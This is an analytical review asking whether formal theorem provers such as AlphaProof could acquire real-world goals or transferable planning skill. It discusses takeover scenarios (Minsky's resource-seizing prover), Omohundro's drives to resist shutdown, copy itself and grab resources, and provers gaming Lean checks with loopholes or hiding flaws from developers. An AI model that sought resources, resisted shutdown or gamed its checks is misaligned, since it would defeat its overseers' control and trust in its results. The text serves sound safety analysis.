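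The choice of what to measure is especially important for language models. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system looks maximally directed toward its own actions if any utility function is allowed. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would therefore reveal very little. One would have to measure it toward some effect of the text, such as whether the kernel accepts a proof. Even then, the result applies only to the setting where it was measured, and the same model could score very differently if a developer gave it internet access.

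Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely one can specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a prover could be directed at this theorem, at proofs in general, or at the checker's approval. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher models the system. That conclusion seems too strong for the question about provers. Once a goal such as acquiring computers is specified, whether a system pursues it when given the opportunity can be a matter of fact.

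### Search inside and outside the network

Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

AlphaProof as a whole is an optimizer, because its search code compares tactics using estimates of how close each one brings it to a proof. People wrote that code and chose its objective. Whether AlphaProof's network has also learned to search is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hand-written tree search reduces the benefit to a network of learning its own. A language model that writes a whole proof in one go has no separate search program, so any search has to happen inside the network or in the reasoning it writes out.

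They also argue that varied tasks encourage learned search. In their simplified model, training has a total amount of optimization power P to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network can do an amount x of its own searching on each task, and giving it that ability uses up f(x) of the training. Training then favors the x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x.

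Suppose f(x) = 10x. Each unit of search then displaces 10/N units of direct tuning for each of the N kinds of task. With five kinds, that is two units of tuning, so the network does better with learned rules of thumb. With a thousand kinds, it is only 0.01. AlphaProof practiced on about 80 million statements, and language models learn from text on nearly every subject, so the argument applies to both.

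Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The model also doesn't settle what objective a learned search would have. They worry most about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real world, and a network that had learned to search for good tactics wouldn't automatically have such an objective.

Abram Demski thinks their definition covers only one kind of optimization. In *Selection vs Control*, he distinguishes a *selection* process, which can try many options and keep the best, from a *control* process, which has only one path and can't undo any step. A guided missile is a controller, and so is a chess program in a real game, although it uses selection to choose each move.

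A tree-search prover mostly does selection, because bad tactics don't appear in the finished proof. But it can't recover computing time, so dividing up the search budget is a control problem. Demski makes the same point about clever search algorithms in general. A language model also does something like control when it writes one proof from beginning to end, since each word limits what can follow. A developer who samples a thousand proofs and keeps one that the kernel accepts adds selection to this process.

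Demski's distinction matters for real-world goals because pursuing them usually requires control. A planner can't undo a failed negotiation or a crashed truck by trying something else. Demski also notes that a system can be a powerful controller without any search. Plants, for example, achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. So finding no search inside a prover's network wouldn't rule out that it steers toward some outcome.

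### Minsky's Riemann Hypothesis machine

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI designed to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might take over Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the task. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig retell this in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In Nick Bostrom's version, from *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI converts the solar system into computing material. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the same scenario but says the idea only "possibly" comes from Minsky.

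The story depends on three things:

- *A goal about the world.* Whether a valid formal proof of the hypothesis exists is a mathematical fact, and no supercomputer can change it. More hardware helps only if the machine wants some event to happen, such as a computer finding the proof.
- *Knowledge that hardware helps.* The machine has to know that it runs on computers, that people can build more of them, and that more of them would improve its chances.
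- *Means to obtain the hardware.* It needs some way to buy, build, steal or persuade people to provide computers.

A network that had learned only from Lean proofs would have no goal outside the proof and wouldn't know that more hardware could help it find one. AlphaProof comes fairly close to this. Its network may have picked up some information about computers from its early training on text, but its search doesn't use that information. A prover built on a general-purpose language model such as Claude knows that hardware helps, and whether it could get more depends on the tools and permissions its developers give it. Minsky's story also assumes that the machine wants the proof enough to do almost anything to get it.

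Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in 2026, and nobody reported that a machine had seized anything, so a prover can evidently succeed without behaving like Minsky's machine. This is only weak evidence about how a prover would behave if it had more freedom, or if it ran out of computing time before it found a proof.

### Omohundro's argument for resource-seeking

Steve Omohundro, who later wrote *Provably Safe Systems* with Tegmark, tried to explain why a machine with a harmless goal would behave like this. He gave the argument in a talk in March 2008, and the transcript is Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*:

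1. An intelligent system takes the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish its goal.
2. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal.
3. If someone switches the system off or changes its goal, its current goal is less likely to come about.
4. So the system will try to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and keep its goal unchanged, unless its designers prevent this.

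Omohundro's example is a chess robot that doesn't want power for its own sake but resists being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off. In the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008) adds that such a robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls these tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find Omohundro's arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical".

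In the talk, Omohundro says it makes no difference whether someone builds the system from neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers. This is true only if the system satisfies step 1, and a theorem prover on its own doesn't have to. AlphaProof's search chooses between tactics, and each tactic leads to another proof state. Renting more chips is not a tactic, and no proof state describes a world in which AlphaProof has more chips, so the search can't represent a plan for acquiring hardware or choose one.

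This reply is convincing for the search program but weaker for a language model inside the search, which may be able to represent plans that the program cannot express. The model can't carry out those plans if the program accepts only tactics, but then the reply depends on that restriction holding.

A system can also come to use more resources without representing them. Suppose a developer automatically gives extra computing time to attempts that reach many new proof states. Training could then favor tactics that produce many states, because attempts with more time succeed more often, even if the network doesn't represent computing time at all. Unlike Minsky's machine, this network couldn't devise a new way to obtain more time. The reply therefore rules out a certain kind of plan, but not every tendency to consume resources.

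Tegmark and Omohundro proposed restricting a prover's output to proofs, which would remove most of the actions that step 1 depends on. But Omohundro had warned in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reason to get past a barrier would treat it as another problem to solve. So the restriction should be easiest to enforce on provers that have no such reason.

### Proofs that satisfy only the checker

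Omohundro also considers a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can change the number without playing chess. Proof training has a similar weakness, because the developer wants proofs of certain theorems but the training program gives a reward whenever a check succeeds.

If a theorem is misstated, a prover can produce a valid proof without solving the intended problem. One old problem is whether a rectangular box can have whole-number lengths for all its edges, its face diagonals and the diagonal through its middle. If someone translates this into Lean and forgets to require edges longer than zero, a prover can answer with a box of size zero, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept the proof.

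The check itself can also be flawed. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` triggers only a warning, so a training program that checked only for error messages would reward a model for writing `sorry` instead of a proof. A bug in Lean's kernel would be another flaw.

Real provers have passed checks without producing what their users wanted, as when MerLean-Prover's code compiled but proved a weaker statement than planned. The problem with the Navier–Stokes proof was different. An October 2026 study by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, but Lean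 could not have detected it because its kernel checks only the formal proof.

These cases confirm that a prover will produce whatever the check accepts, and that the check can differ from what people want. They are much weaker evidence of what aim the model learned, because a model could find a loophole by trying thousands of proofs at random. Training would then make that loophole more likely to be used again, even if the model did not distinguish it from a legitimate proof.

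Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded when a lamp lights up, which happens only if it presses a button. An agent whose goal is light behaves the same as one whose goal is to press the button. Similarly, when a prover is trained with a perfect checker, aiming for correct proofs leads to the same behavior as aiming for the checker's approval. A loophole in the checker would make the two goals lead to different behavior, but a prover that uses the loophole may simply have learned which text earns rewards.

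A prover can exploit a loophole in Lean without having any goals outside the proof. If it finds a box of size zero, it is still following the rules of a fixed formal system. The evidence would be more worrying if a prover recognized that a statement was wrong and hid this from its developers, or if it left the proof environment to change the checker, because it would then be using information about people or computers to get its result.

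### How far ahead a trained model's aims reach

Rohin Shah leads work on the alignment and safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with very broad abilities) at Google DeepMind. He doubts that training will by default produce the kind of aim that Minsky's story depends on. He explained why in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google.

In an interview with Wiblin, Shah accepts that developers could easily train a deceptive model by accident. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning on tasks that last "a week or a month at most", not a year. He would expect a model trained this way to learn to get a high score by the end of the task, by cheating if necessary. Taking over the world makes sense only for a model with a much longer-term and more ambitious aim. Shah considers it plausible that a model trained on short tasks could develop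 such an aim, but that isn't his default prediction.

Training on proofs fits Shah's description well. A NanoProof attempt ends after 512 search iterations, and even AlphaProof's retraining on a single olympiad problem took only days. If a prover learns any aim from this training, the simplest guess is that it aims to get the current proof past the checker. A prover with that aim would have a reason to use a loophole, but little reason to convert the solar system into computers.

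The contrary reading is that training on short tasks doesn't determine how far ahead a network's aims extend. One network might aim to prove the current theorem, and another to prove as many theorems as possible over the next ten years. If nothing in one attempt can affect later attempts, both will do their best on the current theorem and get the same reward, so training can't favor either one based on its results. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favor simpler objectives, other things being equal, and an aim without a deadline may be simpler than an aim with one. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, and in a network trained only on Lean it would presumably apply to aims about proofs and proof states.

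Tasks may also get longer. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote about models that act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, though this describes how long the models can work, not how long their training tasks were. Even a short-term aim can give a system some reason to acquire resources. A system with a one-week deadline would have little reason to conquer the world, but it might have reason to steal some extra computing time. Shah himself points out that most of the subgoals in Omohundro's argument are useful whatever a system's goal is, and that well-behaved models will pursue them too.

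A language-model prover could also pick up aims from outside its proof training. Shah thinks that some of today's apparent scheming may be role-play, with models imitating an evil AI from science fiction. He says researchers now tend to favor removing texts about AI alignment from training data, partly so that models are less likely to learn the character of a malicious AI, which a bad prompt or poor later training might bring out. Unlike a prover trained only on Lean, a language model trained on most of the internet has such a character to imitate, however little its proof training had to do with the outside world.

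## Whether the search method works outside mathematics

Even a prover with no aims outside Lean could contain a planner that a person could use for other goals. Tree search works the same way whatever its states represent. If it can find a sequence of tactics that ends in a proof, perhaps it can also find a sequence of purchases and phone calls that ends in a company takeover.

### What a planner needs before it can take a new goal

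We can write the search as a procedure

P(s, A, F, G) → a₁, a₂, …, aₙ.

A planner P takes a starting state s, the available actions A, a rule F that gives the result of each action, and a test G for the desired outcome. It returns actions that lead from s to a state that passes the test. P does not depend on a particular G, so anyone who has P can give it a different G and get a plan for a different outcome.

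This inference is valid, and provers depend on something very similar. In Lean the theorem is part of the starting state, so a new lemma changes s but not A, F or G. A real-world goal changes all four, so someone has to supply a list of possible actions and a rule that predicts their results.

P may also run out of time on a new problem, because its search is practical only with a policy trained to propose actions for that problem. Without a policy, the search for the 12-step proof in the earlier example would take about 32 years.

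### Yudkowsky and Ngo on red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, debated how closely proving theorems is tied to pursuing goals in the world. Ngo's intuition was that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about real-world outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems requires will imagine it to be more separate from other abilities than it is. Humans prove theorems with the same reasoning they evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another. He therefore found it plausible that skill could also generalize in the other direction, from proving theorems to making axes and manipulating people. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue cars it never saw in training because the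 two tasks have so much in common. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and he expected training to produce overlapping patterns that solve all of them before it produced a separate solution for each.

Later in the debate, Ngo described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and only writes a plan. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer than a system that acts. But he said the same planner, with no change to its internals, would be dangerous if someone gave it the actual world as its hypothetical situation. Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that writing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from carrying it out.

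His argument works for the planner Ngo described, which takes situations in the world as input, whereas AlphaProof takes Lean statements. To use AlphaProof on real-world situations, someone would first have to describe the world in Lean, which is roughly what guaranteed-safe AI requires.

Yudkowsky treated formal proof as an unusually favorable case. He said that a machine mathematician would need something like AlphaZero's search to direct it, but that this outer search might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. A superhuman prover that isn't agentic would therefore plausibly be much easier to build than other superhuman systems. He imagined a "shallow mind" that memorizes a vast number of proof patterns and searches very deeply. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up from the same month, he said he was "pretty fine with something proving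 the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends."

So the 2026 proof isn't evidence against either of them. It also doesn't show that Yudkowsky's shallow prover is possible, because Claude is a general-purpose model.

Yudkowsky expected science to be more dangerous than proof, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. Ngo saw a continuum from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people moving around in physical bodies. Yudkowsky accepted that analyzing data from a particle collider that the AI had neither built nor run would be meaningfully less dangerous.

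Ngo had several reasons to doubt that proving skill would generalize so far:

- *Earlier game-playing systems didn't generalize.* A chess algorithm that beats everyone is "essentially useless for real-world tasks", and policies that play superhuman Go can't do anything else. Ngo expected this trend to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems.
- *Training on short tasks leaves things out.* Running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. A system that never needed these in training might reason brilliantly for a few hours and then forget what it was doing.
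- *Humans are a misleading example.* Evolution selected people for survival and competition, so abilities that occur together in people may come apart in a machine. When nobody knows how several abilities work, it is tempting to treat them as one. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and added that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would expect any creature that can see to hear as well.

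On the second point, Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and still worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold extension surprising. His example of a system that lost coherence was GPT-3, which is a weaker example now that OpenAI describes models that work on their own for days or weeks. But developers have trained newer models to work as agents, so their ability to work for that long may not have come from practice on short problems.

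### New goals and new environments

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. He calls such a search *retargetable*. A route-finding program is a simple example because it accepts any start and destination. It can also plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by first calling itself to find a route to Sacramento.

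This is why Wentworth expects training to produce retargetable search inside networks. Training tends to favor compact solutions, and one search that handles every subproblem takes up less of the network than a separate method for each. He also thinks people have something like this kind of search. For example, over two years, one member of the team behind the forum LessWrong found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates.

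An efficient search needs heuristics, and these are usually specialized. Wentworth argues that a search can generate them by *relaxation*, or ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide to which passages to try first. This guide works for any start and exit in the maze. He argues that, in general, heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time does well to pick a time slot first, whether planning a meeting or a vacation.

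If Wentworth is right about heuristics, a prover should adapt easily to a new theorem but not to a move from Lean to a warehouse. The LessWrong team member constantly changed goals, but within an environment they had known for decades, with the same calendars, shops and kinds of people. In a warehouse, a search trained only in Lean would keep at most its general method for generating heuristics.

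Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using retargetable search for safety. If researchers could find such a search inside a network, they could directly set its target to whatever they wanted the system to pursue. Doing the same to a prover could presumably point its search at a harmful goal, if the search could represent that goal.

In the comments, Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of its skill would be in generating good plans to compare. Replacing the target wouldn't necessarily change which plans it generates. Wentworth replied that he had in mind a search that uses relaxation and calls itself on subproblems, not one that checks whole plans one by one. Shah came to see this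 as a plausible design, but still expected real systems to be much more tuned to the domains they were trained on.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish as an example. Much of its strength comes from specialized ways of judging whether a move is likely to win, and from tables of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those judgments and tables would be useless, even though the board and the rules were the same. So Wentworth's claim that heuristics don't depend much on the goal can fail too. Wentworth replied that such specialized systems aren't general AI, and that general AI carries most of the risk. In effect, he concedes that his claim can fail for a purpose-built prover, which is also a specialized system.

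None of this shows what a language model does internally when it writes a proof. *Searching for Search*, a LessWrong post, argues that researchers know very little about which algorithms neural networks learn and lack a clear definition of search. Hand-coded search programs are easier to study, and some have worked in several domains.

### AlphaZero in chess, Go and Lean

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and used it for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the suggestions to find better moves. The network then trains on the results of games the program plays against itself. The same algorithm was used for all three games, and it learned without human games.

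DeepMind still had to program the rules of each game and train a separate network for it from random weights. A Go network can't play another game, because its input is a Go board and its moves are stone placements. AlphaZero is evidence for both Yudkowsky and Ngo, because the learning procedure was general enough for very different games but each network could play only one.

AlphaProof uses the same cycle of search and training as AlphaZero, but to prove theorems in Lean. The search needed a new rule because some tactics create several open goals, whereas a chess move leads to only one position. Practice was also harder to arrange because a prover needs a supply of theorems, while a chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. AlphaProof's network was first trained on text and reused nothing that AlphaZero's networks had learned about board games.

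### Subgoal Search on boxes, cubes and inequalities

*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) tested one algorithm on the Rubik's Cube, the puzzle game Sokoban, and a set of theorem-proving problems. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The theorems came from INT, a program that generates inequalities together with their proofs from 18 axioms.

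Ordinary search considers one move at a time. Subgoal Search tries to predict what the puzzle or proof will look like several moves later, and then works out how to get there:

1. The planner picks the state that a value network rates as closest to a solution.
2. A second network, the subgoal generator, proposes several states that a solution might reach k moves later. The best k was 3 for inequalities and 4 for the Rubik's Cube, and the main Sokoban tests also used 4.
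3. A low-level policy looks for moves that lead to each proposed state, and the search discards any state that it can't reach.
4. The value network rates the remaining states, and the cycle repeats.

With best-first search as the planner, success rates changed as follows. The search budget is the number of states that the search may visit.

| Problem | Search budget | One move at a time | With subgoals |
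|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities with 15-step proofs | 100 | 24% | 91% |
| Inequalities with 15-step proofs | 400 | 47% | 91% |
| Sokoban, 20 × 20 board | 1,000 | 47% | 70% |
| Sokoban, 20 × 20 board | 5,000 | 58% | 77% |

Subgoal Search solved nearly all of the scrambled Rubik's Cubes, while one-move search solved less than 10%. Adding subgoals to a single-player version of AlphaZero's search also helped a great deal on the inequalities in INT. The INT results were the best at the time, though current provers handle far harder mathematics.

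Czechowski and colleagues suspect that subgoals help because value networks make errors. A small error can misrank two neighboring states, which are almost equally far from a solution, but is less likely to misrank states several moves apart. In an artificial grid with a lot of random error in the values, one-move search reached the target 14% of the time, while Subgoal Search always reached it. This explanation doesn't depend on what the states represent, so the benefit may well extend to other fields with unreliable value estimates.

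The networks had to learn each domain separately, from solved examples. For the Rubik's Cube, the researchers made 30 random moves from the solved position and reversed them. INT makes its proofs in a similar way, by applying random axioms to a trivial statement and reading the steps backward. For Sokoban, the researchers used the successful games of another trained program. Most real-world tasks have no comparable source of solved examples. For instance, making random changes to a merged company and reversing them would not produce a plan for a successful merger.

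On small Sokoban boards, 17% of the proposed subgoals were farther from a solution than the starting state. Another 5% made the puzzle impossible to solve, since a player can push a box into a corner but can't pull it out. These mistakes did no lasting harm because the program made them in a simulation. Czechowski and colleagues list the need for a perfect model of the environment, deterministic moves and expert data among the method's limitations.

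### What moved and what stayed behind

| Component | AlphaZero, from chess to Go | From AlphaZero to AlphaProof | Subgoal Search, from Sokoban to inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Kept | Kept, with a new rule for groups of open goals | Kept |
| Training loop | Kept | Kept, with translated theorems in place of games against itself | Kept, with new solved examples |
| Moves | Replaced | Replaced by tactics | Replaced by axioms and their inputs |
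| Simulator | Replaced | Replaced by Lean | Replaced |
| End condition | Replaced | Replaced by a completed proof | Replaced |
| Policy | Trained from scratch | New network, trained first on text and human proofs | New network in place of a simple exhaustive search |
| Value function | Trained from scratch | New network that estimates the remaining tactics | New network |

The search rule and training loop, both short pieces of code written to be general, carried over every time with some adjustments. For each domain, people had to write or obtain a new set of moves, a new simulator and a new end condition, and training had to produce the rest.

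The Rubik's Cube result shows how much the search depends on its learned parts. Both methods used the same best-first rule, but a network that had learned what a partly solved cube looks like four moves later raised the success rate from under 10% to nearly 100%. With a generator trained on Sokoban, the planner would have had no usable proposals. The algorithm can be reused in a new domain without the learned skill carrying over, so the success of the same search in chess and Lean gives no reason to expect a trained prover to be good at logistics.

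This evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. He was talking about networks trained hard enough to learn deep, general patterns, and a network that accepts only Go boards could never display such patterns in another field. By contrast, the general-purpose Claude model inside MerLean-Prover will also propose steps for a delivery schedule. An engineer who applied MerLean-Prover's procedure to logistics could keep the model but would need something other than Lean to check each step. Whether the model's training on proofs would improve its proposals is a question about transfer, which can't be answered from the history of search algorithms.

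### From prover research to general models

Research on provers that work only in Lean can also improve real-world planning if the methods and the people who developed them move to projects on general-purpose models.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, welcomed AlphaProof's success because strong provers could speed up that work. Kosoy considered this a relatively safe use of AI progress, since theorems don't currently drive the development of more capable systems. Someone replied that the research itself was the greater risk, because what people learn by building provers could help them build general models that reason better, and so bring dangerous AI sooner.

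Kosoy answered that the techniques might not work as well outside mathematics, where there is no easy way to generate large amounts of reliably labeled training data. Kosoy also argued that a responsible project could keep its techniques secret, but was thinking of a hypothetical safety-minded project and didn't count Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a responsible actor. The respondent doubted that secrecy would last, because work on this scale may need a large company's computers, and ideas spread within companies even if the people who had them never work on general models. Language models might also supply the missing labels by judging individual steps of reasoning, though much less reliably than Lean.

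Google has confirmed only part of this. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in 2024, it said its olympiad work had also included an experimental system built on Gemini and its latest research on problem-solving. That system reasoned in ordinary language, without translation into Lean, and the company said its results on that year's problems showed "great promise". So one project developed both a formal prover and a general model's reasoning. The announcement didn't establish that AlphaProof's search, training data or network went into Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also linked the two in a post, but he didn't make clear whether Gemini would be able to call on AlphaProof or would itself improve because of the research.

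If the respondent is right, confining a prover to Lean doesn't remove this risk. A developer could build a prover that outputs only proofs and still use the lessons from that work to train a model that plans in the world.

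## Whether planning skill trained on mathematics improves planning elsewhere

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, before and after reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The training rewarded each correct final answer.

Two of the tests concerned planning. ACPBench consists of written questions about actions, their effects and plans. For example, a question might describe a robot, some rooms and a box, and ask whether a sequence of moves gets the box to the right room. In ToolUse, the model gets a request and some software tools, and has to name the right tool and supply its inputs in the required format.

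| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

If practice at mathematics had built a general planning skill, all four planning scores should have risen. Instead, each model improved on one test and got worse on the other. Gemma learned much less mathematics than Qwen, so it had less to transfer, but that can't explain why its ToolUse score rose by more than nine points.

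The models also differed in their earlier training. Qwen was a base model, which had learned to continue text but had little practice at following instructions, whereas Google had already trained Gemma to follow them. The training problems mattered too. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its ACPBench score rose further, to 72.1%, but its ToolUse score fell to 20.6%.

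Some of these differences may be due to chance. The table gives one score for each trained model, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed. Qwen's ACPBench score also changed less regularly during training than its mathematics scores did. Gemma's fall of 4.3 points on ACPBench is therefore weak evidence that training on mathematics harmed its planning, though it is no evidence of a benefit.

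### Whether training adds strategies or selects them

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by arguing that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their simplified description, the model answers a question x by first choosing a strategy z and then producing an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

Training favors strategies that solve many of the training problems. For a new question, each training problem counts in proportion to how closely its features, the numbers by which the model represents it, overlap with those of the question. Call the most favored strategies S, and call the strategies that can solve the new question M. If π₀ is the original model's distribution over strategies, then at the end of training

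chance of choosing a workable strategy = π₀(S ∩ M | x) / π₀(S | x).

In other words, the model drops every strategy outside S and keeps its original preferences among those in S. The same training can then help one model and harm another. In the following invented example, training on mathematics favors simulating the actions and working backward, but a model can solve the question only by simulating the actions or checking every case.

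| Strategy | Works here? | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the actions | Yes | 30% | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Check every case | Yes | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Work backward | No | 10% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Write equations | No | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| *Any workable strategy* | | *40%* | *75%* | *70%* | *60%* |

Model A wasted half its attempts on equations, so it improved a lot when training removed those attempts. Model B often checked every case, which worked, but it lost that strategy because training on mathematics didn't reward it enough.

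The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- There is a fixed, finite list of strategies, and the model uses the same list for every kind of task.
- Training changes the model's preferences but not the features by which it represents problems.
- The features of different training problems don't overlap, or are at least linearly independent, so training can fit each problem separately.
- Training runs until it converges, with a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the original model.

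To link the choice of strategy to a test score, Cheng and colleagues also assume that practice on mathematics doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. But a model that has worked through thousands of long calculations might well become better at keeping track of where twenty boxes are, whatever strategy it uses. Because the theory excludes this main alternative by assumption, it shows only that reweighting could produce results like those for Qwen and Gemma. It also doesn't predict which model will improve on ACPBench unless someone works out S and M for the questions there.

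The direct evidence for reweighting comes from Qwen's written solutions. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and 16 after, and used a separate language model to label the strategy in each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, and the trained model used one of them all 16 times.

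About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. The 240 questions covered mathematics, science and coding, so nobody has checked whether Qwen's strategies changed in the same way on ACPBench or ToolUse.

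Whether training added a strategy or made an existing one more likely to be used isn't very important to someone worried about what a prover could do. A model that uses a workable strategy 75% of the time is more capable than one that does so 40% of the time, even if both could have used the same strategies. The distinction does affect how far planning skill can transfer, because if training on mathematics only selects among existing strategies, it can't give a model a way of planning that was missing from everything it had read.

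### Gains from answering in the right form

A test score can change without any change in planning. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen made a single correct call to a tool that looks up such facts. After training on mathematics, the model made the same correct call but kept writing, invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so the test marked the answer wrong. Cheng and colleagues think this kind of error helps explain the fall in Qwen's ToolUse score.

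The opposite can happen when training teaches a model to finish its answers properly. Cheng and colleagues took their 48,000 problems from an earlier project, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had trained the same Qwen base model. Reinforcement learning raised the ACPBench score from 10.7% to 65.4% in the earlier experiment and from 54.3% to 66.1% in the later one. The final scores are almost the same, but the gains are 54.7 and 11.8 points.

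Both teams tested the same untrained model, so the 43.6-point difference between their starting scores must come mainly from how they ran the test. For example, they may have worded the questions differently or used different programs to extract the answer. Most of the larger improvement is therefore probably not due to better planning.

Huan and colleagues also trained copies of the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. A larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, either with or without a long stretch of reasoning first.

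| Training on mathematics | AIME 2024 | ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 10.7% |
| Imitating solutions without long reasoning | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 52.0% | 68.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 65.4% |

The copy that improved least on AIME improved most on ACPBench, the reverse of what we would expect if better mathematics had caused the better answers about plans. A simpler explanation is that any of these kinds of training was enough to make the model answer ACPBench questions in a usable form.

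This also distorts the study's main measure of transfer. The *Transferability Index* divides a model's average relative gain on a group of other tests by its average relative gain on mathematics, then multiplies by 100, so zero means no transfer. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning scores 741.5 on the other reasoning tests, mostly because its ACPBench score is more than six times as high as the base model's. Without ACPBench, its index is about –25, because the copy became worse at coding and medical questions.

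Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics, and found that most failed to transfer their gains to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than models trained by imitation. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that imitation usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In their experiment, imitation cut Gemma's ACPBench score from 69.3% to 49.6%. But they found that reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at other tasks.

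### Planning and careful reasoning

Even when a model answers in the right form, a higher score on a planning test may come from better step-by-step reasoning rather than better planning. Checking whether a finished plan works requires applying each action correctly and remembering the result. Making the plan also requires choosing the actions, usually from many possibilities, by thinking about where they will lead. Mathematical training could easily make a model better at checking plans without making it better at choosing actions.

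Better step-by-step reasoning should raise scores on science questions about as much as on planning questions. Better planning should help most where the model must produce the plan itself, and help more as plans get longer. Careful reasoning alone could raise an overall ACPBench score, so a higher score isn't enough to show that planning has improved.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to compare many kinds of puzzle. Their software generates more than 100 types of practice problem, grouped into categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained separate copies of the model on single categories and tested each copy on categories it hadn't practiced.

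| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Algebra | Algorithmic tasks | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |

Training on algebra or logic barely changed scores on the games, which include puzzles that require planning a series of moves. The same training clearly improved scores in several other categories, so these copies had learned something transferable. Training on games, by contrast, raised the algebra score by almost 22 points.

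The small change on games doesn't settle whether planning skill carries over from mathematics. The model may have been too weak for the games, since even a copy that practiced on other games solved only 3.3% of the held-out game problems. The model also had trouble with diagrams written as text, so a failure on a game may not reflect poor planning.

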